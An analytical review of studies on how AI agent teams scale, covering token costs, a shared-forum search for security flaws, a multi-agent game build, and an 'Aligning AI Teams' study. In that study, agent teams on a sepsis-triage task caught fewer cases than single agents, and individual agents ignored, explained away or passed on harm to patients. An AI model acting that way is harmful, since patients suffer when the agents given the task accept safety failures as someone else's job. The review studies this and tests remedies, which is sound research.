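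*How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) found that doubling the number of active human developers on an open-source project typically multiplied its output by 2.5. Another group reached the opposite conclusion. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) attributes part of the disagreement to that group's sample, which included only popular projects with at least 50 developers. Neither result shows what would happen if a manager added people to a project, because volunteers choose which projects to join and may prefer those that are already going well.

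### The Mythical Man-Month study

In November 2026, Wu, Liang and Hu tested a wider range of team sizes in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*. Teams of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16, 24 and 32 agents built eight web applications, including a shop, a library system and a birthday reminder. All the agents ran on a version of Kimi K2, with the same instructions for each role at every size. The researchers call the team size that used the fewest tokens per agent the efficient size. It was about eight agents for seven of the applications and six for the cinema-booking system.

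The label is misleading because customers pay for all the tokens used, and that total rose with every increase in team size. The study doesn't report quality scores or completion times by team size, so it doesn't show that eight agents built a better application than one agent or finished sooner.

A low point in tokens per agent can appear even if the extra agents contribute nothing. Suppose planning takes 64,000 tokens whatever the size of the team, each agent uses 20,000 of its own, and communication adds 1,000 × n². The tokens per agent are then, in thousands,

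64/n + 20 + n.

The average number of tokens per agent is lowest at n = 8, where it is 36,000, compared with 85,000 for a single agent. But the eight agents together use 288,000 tokens, more than three times as many as the single agent. The average falls at first mainly because the fixed number of tokens used for planning is divided among more agents.

Wu and colleagues then propose a structured team, in which a coordinator divides the work among specialists and collects the results, and specialists contact one another only where the work requires it. The number of links then grows in proportion to the team instead of with its square. They compared this design with MetaGPT, a system whose agents take the roles of a software company, and with Claude Code, on five applications:

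| Comparison | Required functions completed | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured team / MetaGPT | 84% / 51% | 7,637 / 1,896 | 136 / 24 |
| Structured team / Claude Code | 85.7% / 82.0% | 7,437 / 7,280 | 215 / 160 |

The structured team completed far more than MetaGPT but used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long. MetaGPT might have done better with a similar budget. The structured team scored 3.7 points higher than Claude Code, mostly because of gains on two of the five applications. It was also slower than Claude Code, but most of the extra time came from one application, and it was only about 6 per cent slower on the other four.

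The token averages in the second row are also doubtful. For one application, both systems are listed as using 1,174 tokens, but Claude Code's version had 1,070 lines of working code, which could not fit in so few tokens. More importantly, the researchers didn't vary the size of the structured team or compare it with an unstructured team of the same size, so the experiment doesn't show whether structure lets a team grow larger before it slows down.

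The Surgical Team Model is named after Brooks's idea that one expert should do the critical work while others assist. The teams that Zarov and colleagues trained came closer to this idea than that design did. Many developed a lead engineer that built more than any other agent and spent 6.5 per cent of its actions on coordination, compared with 31 per cent for the other specialists.

### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

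In Anthropic's search for security flaws, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws, while independent agents found 21. Within each project's core code, however, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Forum agents running on Opus 4.8 found 41. The forum agents also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, so they may have gained from working together as well as from choosing where to look.

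The forum agents found only 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws, or 57 per cent. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second, and similar reasoning gives a rough estimate here. If the 133 or so flaws that the forum agents found in the core code are also about 57 per cent of all the flaws there, the total is about 230, and they missed close to 100. The true total is probably higher, because both groups of agents tend to find the easy flaws first.

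That would explain why the forum agents kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate throughout the run. On such a task, more searching stays useful for a long time. But Anthropic ran the forum only with 45 agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether 90 agents would find flaws twice as fast.

### Ten to eighty agents building a game

Anthropic's game-building experiment varied the size of the group from 10 to 80 agents. The researchers measured the fraction of proposed changes that the agents merged, and how much of the files an agent worked on had been written by other agents.

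The fraction of proposed changes that were merged fell as the groups grew, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In the groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, and they left most of these changes unresolved. The decline probably came from conflicting edits to the same files. It is roughly what Gunther's law predicts when b is large, although the experiment counted merged changes, not useful work.

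Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview worked as if each file could have only one writer. This makes b small, but it also means that they rarely built on one another's work. Only Sonnet 5 agents kept merging most of their changes while sharing files.

Anthropic also tried organising the groups. One set of instructions prescribed teams, such as core programming, art direction and play-testing, and another put a chief executive in charge of everyone. Neither made much difference. In every version, the game ran too fast for people to follow and had an interface they couldn't understand. A team can therefore solve the problem of conflicting edits and still produce a bad game, because the pieces can fit into the code without anyone having checked the whole game.

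### Who checks the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied that second problem. It compared one agent with a fixed team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers), so its results don't show how the problem changes with each added agent. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, but a missed case is fatal.

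The instructions were to produce a program that catches at least 95 per cent of cases and costs at most 1,000 dollars per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them while discharging everyone else already costs an average of 1,445 dollars per patient. The agents had to sacrifice one of the goals, and the teams sacrificed more safety.

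With Mythos Preview, the team's catch rate was 59 points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 points or less with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. More capable models don't always have larger gaps, though. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 with the other four models. The goals conflict, so a team that scores lower on safety usually scores higher on cost or readership. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard because it reflects how a fully informed model weighs the two goals.

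A language model then read the records of each run. Teams were less likely than the single agent to test the complete sepsis program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed. Agents often kept to their assigned part and ignored the harm, explained it away or left it to somebody else. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, which they first studied in bystanders to emergencies. Averaged over the five models, the single agent led by 24 points, and that lead fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing. For the news task, these behaviours consistently explained the gap only with Opus 4.7.

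A shared group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but not reliably. Agents can all learn about a problem through chat without any of them acting on it, much as discussion in the hidden-profile experiment often failed to reveal the decisive facts. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help either, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

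Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked better, though unevenly across models. The most reliable remedy combined the lead with a document in which the project manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. The document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts, while the lead tested and repaired the whole. With both, the team caught about as many sepsis cases as a single agent whose instructions stressed safety. On the news task, this closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6.

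All the models were Claude models, so the remedy may work less well with others. The researchers also tried telling each of the eight programmers that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem they saw, wherever it came from. On the sepsis task, this instruction didn't close the gap.
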